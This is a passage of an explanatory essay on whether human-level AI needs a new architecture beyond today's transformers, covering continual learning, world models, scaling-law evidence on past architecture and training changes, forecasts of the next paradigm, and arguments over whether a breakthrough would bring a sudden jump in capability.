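The usual reply is that a model can learn by keeping notes and reading them later, without changing its parameters. Genewein and colleagues compare such notes with human culture.

How much notes can help depends partly on the architecture. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. In other designs, such as Mamba, the work grows only in proportion to the length. The blogger thought the computation required for long contexts was a fundamental barrier and doubted that long contexts would be enough for large software projects. Yet Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes the transfer of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language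 to another in under two weeks. That project is large but unusually well specified, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do.

Sutskever accepts the criticism but draws a different conclusion about the goal. He says humans aren't AGIs if the term means being able to do every job already, because people start out knowing little and rely on learning. He imagines a superintelligence as like a brilliant 15-year-old who is eager to become a doctor or a programmer. His company has raised $3 billion, and he expects its system to learn this way after release.

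### Learning from few examples

Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. A model trained this way can win contests but, when asked to fix a bug, can introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

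People and AI models learn from very different amounts of data. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, while someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through fewer than a billion words in 20 years. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* makes the same comparison with driving. Learner drivers in Florida need 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,000 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation.

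One possible explanation is that evolution has done the missing training. The human genome holds a few billion bits, and selection has refined it for a very long time. Sutskever finds this plausible for seeing and moving, which our ancestors also needed, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them for commercial reasons, so nobody outside his company can check them. He also concedes that human neurons may do more computing than we think, which would make people harder to match.

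Evolution could also have produced the better way of learning. That wouldn't make today's methods adequate, but it would mean that developers are looking for something that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. They may not need it, though. Each teenager has to learn to drive separately, whereas a company can train one system and copy it into every car. By the figures above, Waymo's cars have driven as far as 200,000 learners, fewer than learn to drive in a large country each year. Copying makes up for slow learning when many users need the same skill. It helps much less with one firm's habits or one patient's history, where only a few examples may exist.

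François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised, has made the related argument that companies pay large numbers of people to write training examples that fill gaps in a model's abilities, making it seem more intelligent than it is. This would explain why models are good at whatever people test. It is harder to explain GPT-6 Astra's large gains on unfamiliar games in 2026 this way, though practice on many similar games might have helped.

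Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is among the researchers who want machines to learn mainly by trial and error and rely much less on human examples. In a message that R&D World quotes, he praised Gary Marcus for his long campaign against language models. Someone can believe, as Sutton argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods with a lot of computing power beat hand-coded human knowledge, and still dislike language models because they depend so heavily on human text. R&D World, however, treats the message as a change of heart from that essay.

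Trial and error also provides little information per attempt. A long task that ends in success or failure gives the learner at most one bit, however many actions it took. If the learner succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, it gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. For tasks that last a month, this would be far too slow. As a remedy, Sutskever suggests a value function, a part of the system that estimates how well the task is going before it ends. For example, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that the move was bad.

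### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has long argued that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks a mind needs a world model to predict what will happen next and what would happen if the mind acted differently. Text describes the world only indirectly, so a model trained on every book about driving still can't drive.

LeCun thinks video alone doesn't solve this if the system has to predict every pixel. In a film of a tree in the wind, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and it hardly ever matters, so a system that tries will waste much of its computation. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), first compresses its input into a more abstract description and then predicts the next description. On command, a robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before.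 LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, wants to build systems that can try out actions in such a model before taking them. At present this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

Despite its name, JEPA changes the training as much as the architecture, because its main novelty is what the network has to predict. The networks inside V-JEPA 2 are transformers. Even if LeCun is right that today's language models cannot lead to human-level AI, transformers might still be part of a system that reaches it.

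One good reply is that predicting text well seems to require some knowledge of what the text is about. Transformer, which takes the critics seriously, accepts that language models have built complex internal representations. Another is that the large companies are also working on world models. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Whether today's architecture is enough also depends a lot on how AGI is defined. A system that could do most office work but couldn't load a dishwasher might count as an AGI for Genewein and colleagues, whose test consists of cognitive tasks.

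### Planning and judgement

The AAAI panel said reasoning models are weak at long-term planning and continual learning, and lack human-like memory for events. Proponents of world models attribute the weakness in planning to a poor grasp of cause and effect. Someone who has to "launch in a new market", for example, must break the task into steps and smaller steps, and foresee how each will affect the rest.

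Sutskever suggests that people also have a very reliable value function, which evolution tied to their emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. If judgement depends on something like this value function, a model may not learn it from text. Sutskever is unsure about that, however, and thinks deep learning can supply one. He also says that anything one can do with a value function is possible without it, just more slowly, so by his account the lack of one is very unlikely to make human level unreachable.

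Genewein and colleagues describe a subtler problem with systems that learn to act from records of what other people did. Suppose doctors prescribe a certain drug after a blood test shows an infection, but the records leave out the test. A model trained on them will learn that patients who get the drug have the infection. If it then prescribes the drug itself, it may treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient is infected. More records of the same kind don't help. The system has to act and see what happens, or learn from data that include the missing cause. Either remedy would work with an unchanged transformer.

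Breaking a long project into short tasks isn't a full solution either. A programmer who finishes one part of a project usually understands the rest a little better, and enough of these small insights can change the whole plan. If a separate copy of the model does each part and then forgets it, those insights are lost. Much of the planning problem may therefore be a continual learning problem, so solving one would help with the other.

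### One mechanism or several?

Marcus makes the most general case against a single large network. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that such systems often fail when a task differs from those in their training, a point he first made in 1998. His examples included image generators that drew five hands when asked for three, and wiring diagrams that could kill someone. He thinks the human mind has different parts that work in different ways, whereas language models rely on one operation, attention, and a lot of data. He therefore favours changing the architecture itself, to hybrids that combine neural networks with other methods.

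Marcus's favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein program. It shows how well specialised AI can work, but it is a neural network, so its success doesn't count against that approach. Nor does it show that general systems must fail. Marcus acknowledges this when he suggests that AGI may be the wrong goal for now.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is betting instead on one model that handles nearly everything. In 2026 he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. In practice, the two positions have moved closer together than the rhetoric suggests. Today's models write programs, run them and use the results, so exact calculation happens outside the network. Supporters of hybrids could call this a partial victory, but advocates of one big model could answer that the network learned when to use the tools and nobody had to redesign it.

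### Forming new concepts

The "abstraction barrier" is a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. Language models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. The models may be very good at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the theories of gravitation and electromagnetism.

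That seems right, but no single person could pass this test either, and the test based on dates has the same weakness. The discovery took many people more than two centuries, with telescopes and laboratories. A fair test would give the AI instruments and let many copies work together for a long time. Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They place the barrier between AGI and superintelligence, and suggest that large groups of AI systems might get past human level even if no single system could. The median human has never founded a science, so the abstraction barrier is no reason to think that today's architecture will fail to reach that level.

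How much a new architecture would help depends on why the barrier exists. Lerchner argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. Taken strictly, this argument would apply to any computer program, including LeCun's. If the problem is only that models learn from text, the solution is to train them on raw sensor data and let them run experiments. Progress would then be limited by how fast chemicals react and organisms grow, however fast the AI could think.

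### How earlier claims have fared

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have a poor record of prediction. In the late 1950s, the New York Times described the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 most of the field had abandoned neural networks for hand-written rules, but every large language model today descends from the neural-network approach.

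More recent claims have become outdated faster. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited a study in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on simple problems that must be solved step by step. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that much smaller public models beat chance on the cup problem if they can write out their reasoning. In August 2025, Second Thoughts argued that if models really learned new ideas from a few examples in their context, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Thirteen months later, Astra solved most of ARC-AGI-3. The same post raised the possibility that AI solved hard mathematics problems only by brute force or with obscure theorems. By 2026, the results that Genewein and colleagues list included a machine-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. A proof can still be inelegant, so it remains an open question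 whether AI solves such problems through insight.

Marcus's predictions have held up better. He said that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed. But he also said in October 2025 that the benefits of scaling were already fading, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen at about its earlier pace. This doesn't quite refute him, because companies changed their training methods as well as their spending. Sutskever said, more cautiously, that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and he called the coming period an "age of research".

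Several of the deficits were still measurable in the autumn of 2026. Leading models had frozen parameters, and reasoning models did much worse without their written reasoning. Genewein and colleagues report that models continue to struggle with decisions in interactive settings. It is also easy to compare the amount of data models need with the amount a person encounters in a lifetime. But few researchers measure continual learning directly. A simple test would be to give a system 50 similar jobs in the same unfamiliar company and measure how much better it does the last than the first. Running the test once with notes and once with updated parameters would show how much frozen parameters limit performance.

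## What have past changes of architecture and training done for AI?

If human-level AI needs a new architecture, earlier changes are the best guide to how much one would help and how soon it might come. Developers have replaced the main architecture of language models once in the past decade and have changed training methods more often. Researchers can roughly estimate the effects of both kinds of change.

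### How to measure a better design

A language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve as its developers use more computing power. Some error always remains, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The rest is the reducible error, which is roughly

a · C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power used in training, and a and α are numbers that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A better design can lower a, which saves a fixed fraction of computing power, for example half, whatever the size of the model. It can also raise α, which makes the error fall faster as computing power grows, so the saving is larger for larger models.

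Small differences in α greatly change how much computing power developers need to reduce error. To halve the reducible error, they need 2^(1/α) times as much, which is about a million times for a design with α = 0.05 and about a thousand times for one with α = 0.1. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, that increase would take ten years with the first design and five with the second.

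The rocket equation has the same form as the scaling law, though scaling studies don't draw the comparison. More computing power is like more fuel, and a higher α is like a faster exhaust, which gets more speed from the same fuel. Doubling the exhaust speed cuts a required mass ratio of a million to a thousand, and doubling α reduces the required computing power in the same way. Lowering a is like launching from a moving aircraft, which gives the rocket a fixed head start.

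### From recurrent networks to transformers

Until 2017 the best language models were mostly recurrent networks, especially long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each one. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost, even if it matters later. A transformer can look back at the whole text. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips.

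Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on web text and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale. Halving the reducible error would take about 31,000 times the computing power with an LSTM and about 1,700 times with a transformer.

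| Point of comparison | Computing power an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| A fairly high error | 7.9 times |
| A lower error | 29 times |
| Computing power of 2017 models (extrapolated) | 77 times |
| Computing power of 2023 models (extrapolated) | 352 times |

Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 12 doublings. The move to transformers accounts for about eight and a half of these (72%). Nearly two more come from a 2022 finding, usually named after the model Chinchilla, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Everything else adds less than one and a half doublings. But these shares apply to models as large as those of 2023. For very small models, the gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold.

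The large figures depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 models used roughly five orders of magnitude more computing power than the experiments covered. When Gundlach and colleagues made the assumed gap between the two exponents a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, though the transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of it. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

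*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis, estimated a much smaller advantage for the transformer, about sevenfold. That is 20% of nine years' gains when counted in doublings, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues, however, quote a 60-fold advantage from the same analysis. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, a single figure can be right for only one scale, so part of the disagreement may be about which models to compare.

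### Successors and modifications

The newest rivals of the transformer, such as Mamba and other state-space models and the related Gated DeltaNet (GDN), bring back the fixed-size summary in forms that chips can process in parallel. Many developers combine these layers with ordinary attention in hybrid models.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a transformer, a pure GDN model and a hybrid in which only every fourth layer is a full transformer block. The hybrid needs less data and less computing power than the transformer to reach the same error. This advantage comes from a lower constant in the scaling law, while the exponents of the three designs are statistically indistinguishable. This suggests that the hybrid reduces the data and computing power needed by a useful but fixed factor, whereas the gain from the 2017 change grew with scale.

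These comparisons use small models too. *Olmo Hybrid* fits its scaling laws to models of 60 to 760 million parameters. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) goes up to 3 billion parameters, but its largest compute budget is about a thirtieth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as the 2023 level. A small difference in exponents could easily go unnoticed at these sizes and still matter at the frontier.

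Some modifications of the transformer do seem to raise the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) start training with a shallow network and add layers partway through. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the extra depth may be more useful later in training. With a budget of 10^20 operations, this saves a factor of 1.55 over an ordinary transformer, and the saving is a factor of 1.8 for a larger model at about ten times that budget. A smaller change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back the output of an early block, saves a factor of 1.25.

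Chen and colleagues expect the gap to grow from 1.8 to 2.7 at 10^25 operations. That would be an increase of about 10% for every tenfold increase in computing power, whereas Gundlach's exponents imply that the LSTM's disadvantage nearly doubles each time. If the fit holds, the effect is real but small compared with the transformer's.

A more important modification may be the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that find that the gain grows with scale. One puts it at about sevenfold at 10^22 operations, and the other at already 20-fold at 10^20. Their figures don't agree, but both suggest that twofold is too low an estimate for large models.

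### Many small changes or a few large ones?

Unlike Gundlach, Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains of the past decade largely to many incremental changes, and only in small part to breakthroughs like the transformer. There is plenty of evidence that such changes add up. In one public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations affecting almost every part of the system.

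Improvements can overlap, however. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, the gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. When they undid four of the main refinements made to transformers since 2017, α fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

A single invention can also look like steady progress. If developers only make the same transformer design larger each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer doesn't change. An estimate that uses an old model as its baseline may therefore count one invention repeatedly.

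Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post, Patel and Han paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. Better text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest design change, the switch to transformers. It also used small models and fairly easy multiple-choice tests, and careful text selection may matter less for large models.

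Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered little. Training very large networks tends to break down, for instance when the numbers inside the network grow out of control or the chips run out of memory, and much of the research on models has gone into preventing this. A change that lets researchers use a hundred times more computing power may be necessary for progress even if it doesn't reduce the computing power a small experiment needs.

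These findings can be reconciled. Most changes have been small, and together with better data they account for much of the progress since transformers took over. But the switch to transformers, the only replacement of the architecture, probably achieved more than any one of them, and most of its benefit came later, as developers scaled them up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes that better data and a few changes whose value grows with scale may explain most of the gains.

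### Training models to reason

The largest recent change was in training rather than architecture. In 2024 developers began to train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely.

Progress on general measures sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index), two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI now estimates that reasoning models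 gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 6 for other models.

Pairs of similar models give more direct evidence. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which answers without long reasoning. It released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base network, 25 days later. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model on the same day, and the reasoning version scores 5.7 points higher. At 6 points a year, each gap equals about a year of progress. Neither gap can come from a new architecture or a much larger network.

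Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early reasoning models improved on three science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly ten times more computing power in pretraining. Part of that gain comes from letting the model compute for longer before it answers. This is hard to separate from the effect of the new training, which taught models to use the extra time well.

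It is less certain that reasoning training caused the faster pace. Epoch AI dates the change on its own index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* finds a similar date for the change in METR's time horizons, although Epoch AI dates that change to October. The same analysis also finds that several models without written reasoning are on the faster trend.

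Epoch's table strengthens this objection, because ordinary models seem to have sped up too. Their average gain of 6 points a year combines an almost flat year with a fast one. The best score rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to only 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. None of the record holders during that 11-point rise was a reasoning model. The margins of error are several points wide, so the flat year may be partly noise.

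At about the same time, developers also used more reinforcement learning in general, including on models that answer directly, and improved their data. They also focused on mathematics and programming, which weigh heavily in the three measures that show acceleration. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration, though it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

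The new training may also have worked only because earlier training had made models good enough to benefit from it. Reinforcement learning barely improves a model that hardly ever succeeds. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) calls the advance partly a data breakthrough, because better data had made models good enough to succeed occasionally. If so, this was a threshold effect well below human level, produced by steady improvement on an unchanged architecture.

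Reasoning training almost certainly caused a one-time gain equal to about a year of progress at the earlier pace. It probably also explains part of the faster pace since then, but nobody has shown how much. The slowdown that some forecasters expected in 2026 or 2027 had not clearly appeared in the Epoch index by September 2026.

### How long until the next one?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't put AGI safely far away. He lists the landmarks that led to today's language models:

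- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- written-out reasoning in 2024

He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects a change as large as the transformer in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For a change as large as deep learning, he estimates 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

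His figures fit a simple formula. If T years have passed since the last change, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

T / (T + t)

At T = 9, this formula gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, so "three to nine years" is the optimistic part of a very wide range. The formula assumes that today is a random moment between two changes, and it uses no information about AI except one date.

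Past cases give the rule little support. The LSTM dates from 1997, so in 2016 the rule would have given a successor only a 5% chance of appearing within a year, but the transformer appeared in 2017. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have put the next landmark in 1985, but deep learning arrived in 2010. Neither case refutes the rule, because its range of predictions is wide enough to allow almost any date.

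The estimate depends more on the choice of landmarks than on the formula. Neither entry after 2017 changed the architecture. If AGI needs another change on the scale of reasoning training, which is two years old, the rule gives an even chance of one within two years. If it needs a replacement for the transformer, the nine-year estimate applies. People also choose landmarks in hindsight. Someone may already have published the transformer's successor without anyone recognizing its importance, because a design with a better scaling exponent can look ordinary in small experiments.

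Alexander accepts that good ideas may become harder to find, but replies that the number of researchers has grown very fast and that AI may soon add to it. Another objection is that developers would need time to exploit a new design, as they did in the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. He says they spent most of that time scaling up, and companies now have the chips. This second reply is less convincing, because Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took many years to learn how best to scale transformers. A different architecture might need similar work. However, Forethought argues that abundant computing power makes a much better design easier to recognise, since even a clumsy version would beat the old one at large scale.

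Alexander's main conclusion holds despite these problems. The record doesn't justify confidence that a new paradigm is decades away, or much confidence that one is nine years away.

### When is a modified transformer a new architecture?

The next architecture may not have a clear starting date. Even the transformer was partly a modification of recurrent translation systems, to which researchers had added attention about three years earlier. The transformer removed the recurrence and combined attention with several other ideas. Developers are now adding recurrent layers back to transformers.

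Whether a design counts as a new architecture can depend on whether one judges it by its parts or by how it scales. Three quarters of the layers in the hybrid model from *Olmo Hybrid* are not transformer blocks, but its error falls with the same exponent as a transformer's. The designs of Chen and colleagues are a minor modification that still uses ordinary transformer blocks, yet they seem to have a better exponent. Judging by scaling would therefore classify their designs, but not the hybrid, as a new architecture.

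Architectures can also be compared by what they can compute in principle. An LSTM can follow the five cups through a list of moves of any length because it updates its summary after every move, but a transformer that answers immediately can't. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, the most successful change of architecture so far, therefore lost an ability, and developers later made up for it by having models write out their reasoning.

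Alexander treats AI designs as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and today's language models will share, rather than answering yes or no to whether AGI needs a new architecture. LeCun expects both to descend from deep learning, but doesn't expect AGI to descend from language models. Marcus expects the two to be more distantly related. Genewein and colleagues draw the line between the present paradigm and a new one differently, and discuss even Mamba, which replaces attention, among the "evolutions" of the present one.

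If the first AGI were a hybrid that kept some attention, ran some layers in a loop and updated its parameters as it worked, both those who say today's architecture is sufficient and those who say it isn't could claim to have been right. To make their claim testable, those who say it is insufficient would have to name in advance which part must be replaced, such as attention, next-word prediction or frozen parameters, though only attention is strictly part of the architecture.

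## Would a new architecture bring a sudden jump?

If AI needs a new architecture, the change might barely affect the existing trend, or it might lift AI far above it within months. In 2025, Steven Byrnes made the most detailed case for a sudden jump. Unlike most such arguments, his doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

### Byrnes's case

Byrnes starts from the belief that language models will never become AGI, whatever data, training or tools developers add. His example of what they lack is the ability to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. A commenter objected that hardly any human could do this, and Byrnes replied that he meant it as an illustration, not a definition. He doesn't defend the belief at length, and he expected events to settle it soon. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts somewhat against him, because he thinks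 language models lack the ability to work out things they haven't been taught, though playing a puzzle game is very different from running a company for years.

Byrnes's second step is that a far better learning algorithm exists and is fairly simple. His evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with similar layers. Its design has to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and simulations based on them can only do toy tasks. Byrnes infers that at least one important idea about learning is still undiscovered.

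He also guesses that training the new kind of AI to human level would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do this in 23 days at full speed.

The most important step in the argument is the estimate of how much research remains once the new design starts to do impressive things. Byrnes estimates that reaching superintelligence from there would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* estimates millions. A team of 30 could finish 30 person-years of work within a year. The same team would need more than 30,000 years to do a million person-years, so in that case progress could be fast only if AI did most of the research.

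Byrnes expects so little work to remain because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but may not take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created their own sign language. Byrnes can't think of anything that would stop such a system short of superintelligence without also stopping it much earlier, before it did anything impressive. Once it reached human level, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or copy it and merge what the copies learned.

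Byrnes therefore expects the rise to superintelligence to take between zero and two years, and doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run. A small group would probably do it, since it wouldn't require a giant data centre. AI might speed up the last part by doing research on itself, but he thinks the decisive change would already have happened. He expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years.

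### Strengths on arrival and spare chips

A related argument starts from the fact that language models already know more than any person, can take in more text at once and work faster. If they lack only one ingredient of general intelligence, the first system to have it might also have all these strengths. Even a crude first version could then be the most capable mind on Earth. Yudkowsky has guessed that superintelligence is zero to two transformer-sized breakthroughs away. If the number is one rather than zero, this argument implies that the breakthrough could bring a sudden jump in capability.

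A system that builds on a language model would differ somewhat from the one Byrnes describes, which starts from nothing. It would inherit the language model's knowledge, but it would also need a large company's computing power, and it might look like an upgrade to an existing product. Byrnes's system wouldn't know everything, but he expects it to master an unfamiliar field in about a day.

AI Impacts points out that people can often use a machine's strengths before the machine can replace them. Cars won't suddenly get better at navigation when they start driving themselves, because human drivers already navigate by computer. Researchers can likewise use a language model's knowledge today. They can't use its speed in the same way, because a project still has to wait for them to do their part.

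Spare computing power could make a jump larger. By Byrnes's estimate, the computing power that trained GPT-4 could train a thousand of the new systems, or one of them with a thousand times as much computing power. But AI Impacts argues that plentiful hardware can't cause a jump by itself, because the new software must already be far better than the old. For example, anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers at once, but little changes because those computers already have one that is only slightly worse.

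The same chips could also make the rise smoother. One of Byrnes's critics expects the first working version to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Companies could still run it in their data centres, long before anybody could train it on a gaming computer. If its efficiency then improved threefold a year, matching the brain would take more than six years, or three at tenfold a year. Byrnes expects this stage to be much shorter, because developers who understood the brain in outline could get the missing details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

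The critic also examined Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes says getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. The critic estimates that in Go, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. A company that had to build up to this by quadrupling its computing power each year would need two and a half to four years, but one that already had the chips could do it almost at once.

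### How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) gives a rough idea of how common such jumps are. It measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

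The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress in 20 of the trends, and a large one in 15. Many of these trends were too noisy or sparse to show clearly what people should have expected. Only ten events produced a large jump that clearly departed from the earlier trend.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
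|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
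| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Four of the ten jumps involve crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump that came with aeroplanes to a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't make the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

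Other jumps happened on measures that mattered little to the people paying for the technology. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. AI Impacts found that trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, while other trends averaged 0.7.

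The two closest parallels to Byrnes's scenario are nuclear weapons and superconductors, which both depended on new basic science. Nuclear weapons also needed a critical mass of material, and by the time physicists understood that such weapons were possible, a huge project to build them was already worthwhile. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they delivered explosive power more cheaply. With superconductors, physicists had thought that theory ruled out working temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a new class of material that worked at around that temperature, and a year later they found another in the same class that worked above 90. Progress was much faster from then on. Of the 38 trends, 15 changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump.

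On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 2% over 20 years. This is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped and then studied the promising ones. *a prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate, rougher check of 50 technologies, which found 12 big jumps. It guesses that about four would survive a closer look, but suggests that even four is probably too many.

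This record is weaker evidence against a jump in AI than it seems, because AI is improving so fast. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 150 points, nearly four times the rise from GPT-4 to Astra. A jump equal to two years of progress would be 30 points, about three quarters of that rise. If that happened overnight, it would shock people, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump. AI Impacts is unconvinced by the arguments it has seen for a large jump near AGI, but considers the question open.

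### Does a weaker version come first?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gives the best-known reason to expect a gradual rise. He thinks the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI, because somebody can usually make a slightly worse version of a valuable thing earlier. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows and improved through a long series of inventions.

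Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" rise would be extraordinary. Yudkowsky replied that he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. He also thinks that claims like Christiano's often come true in ways that the people making them did not imagine. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast rise a chance of about one in three.

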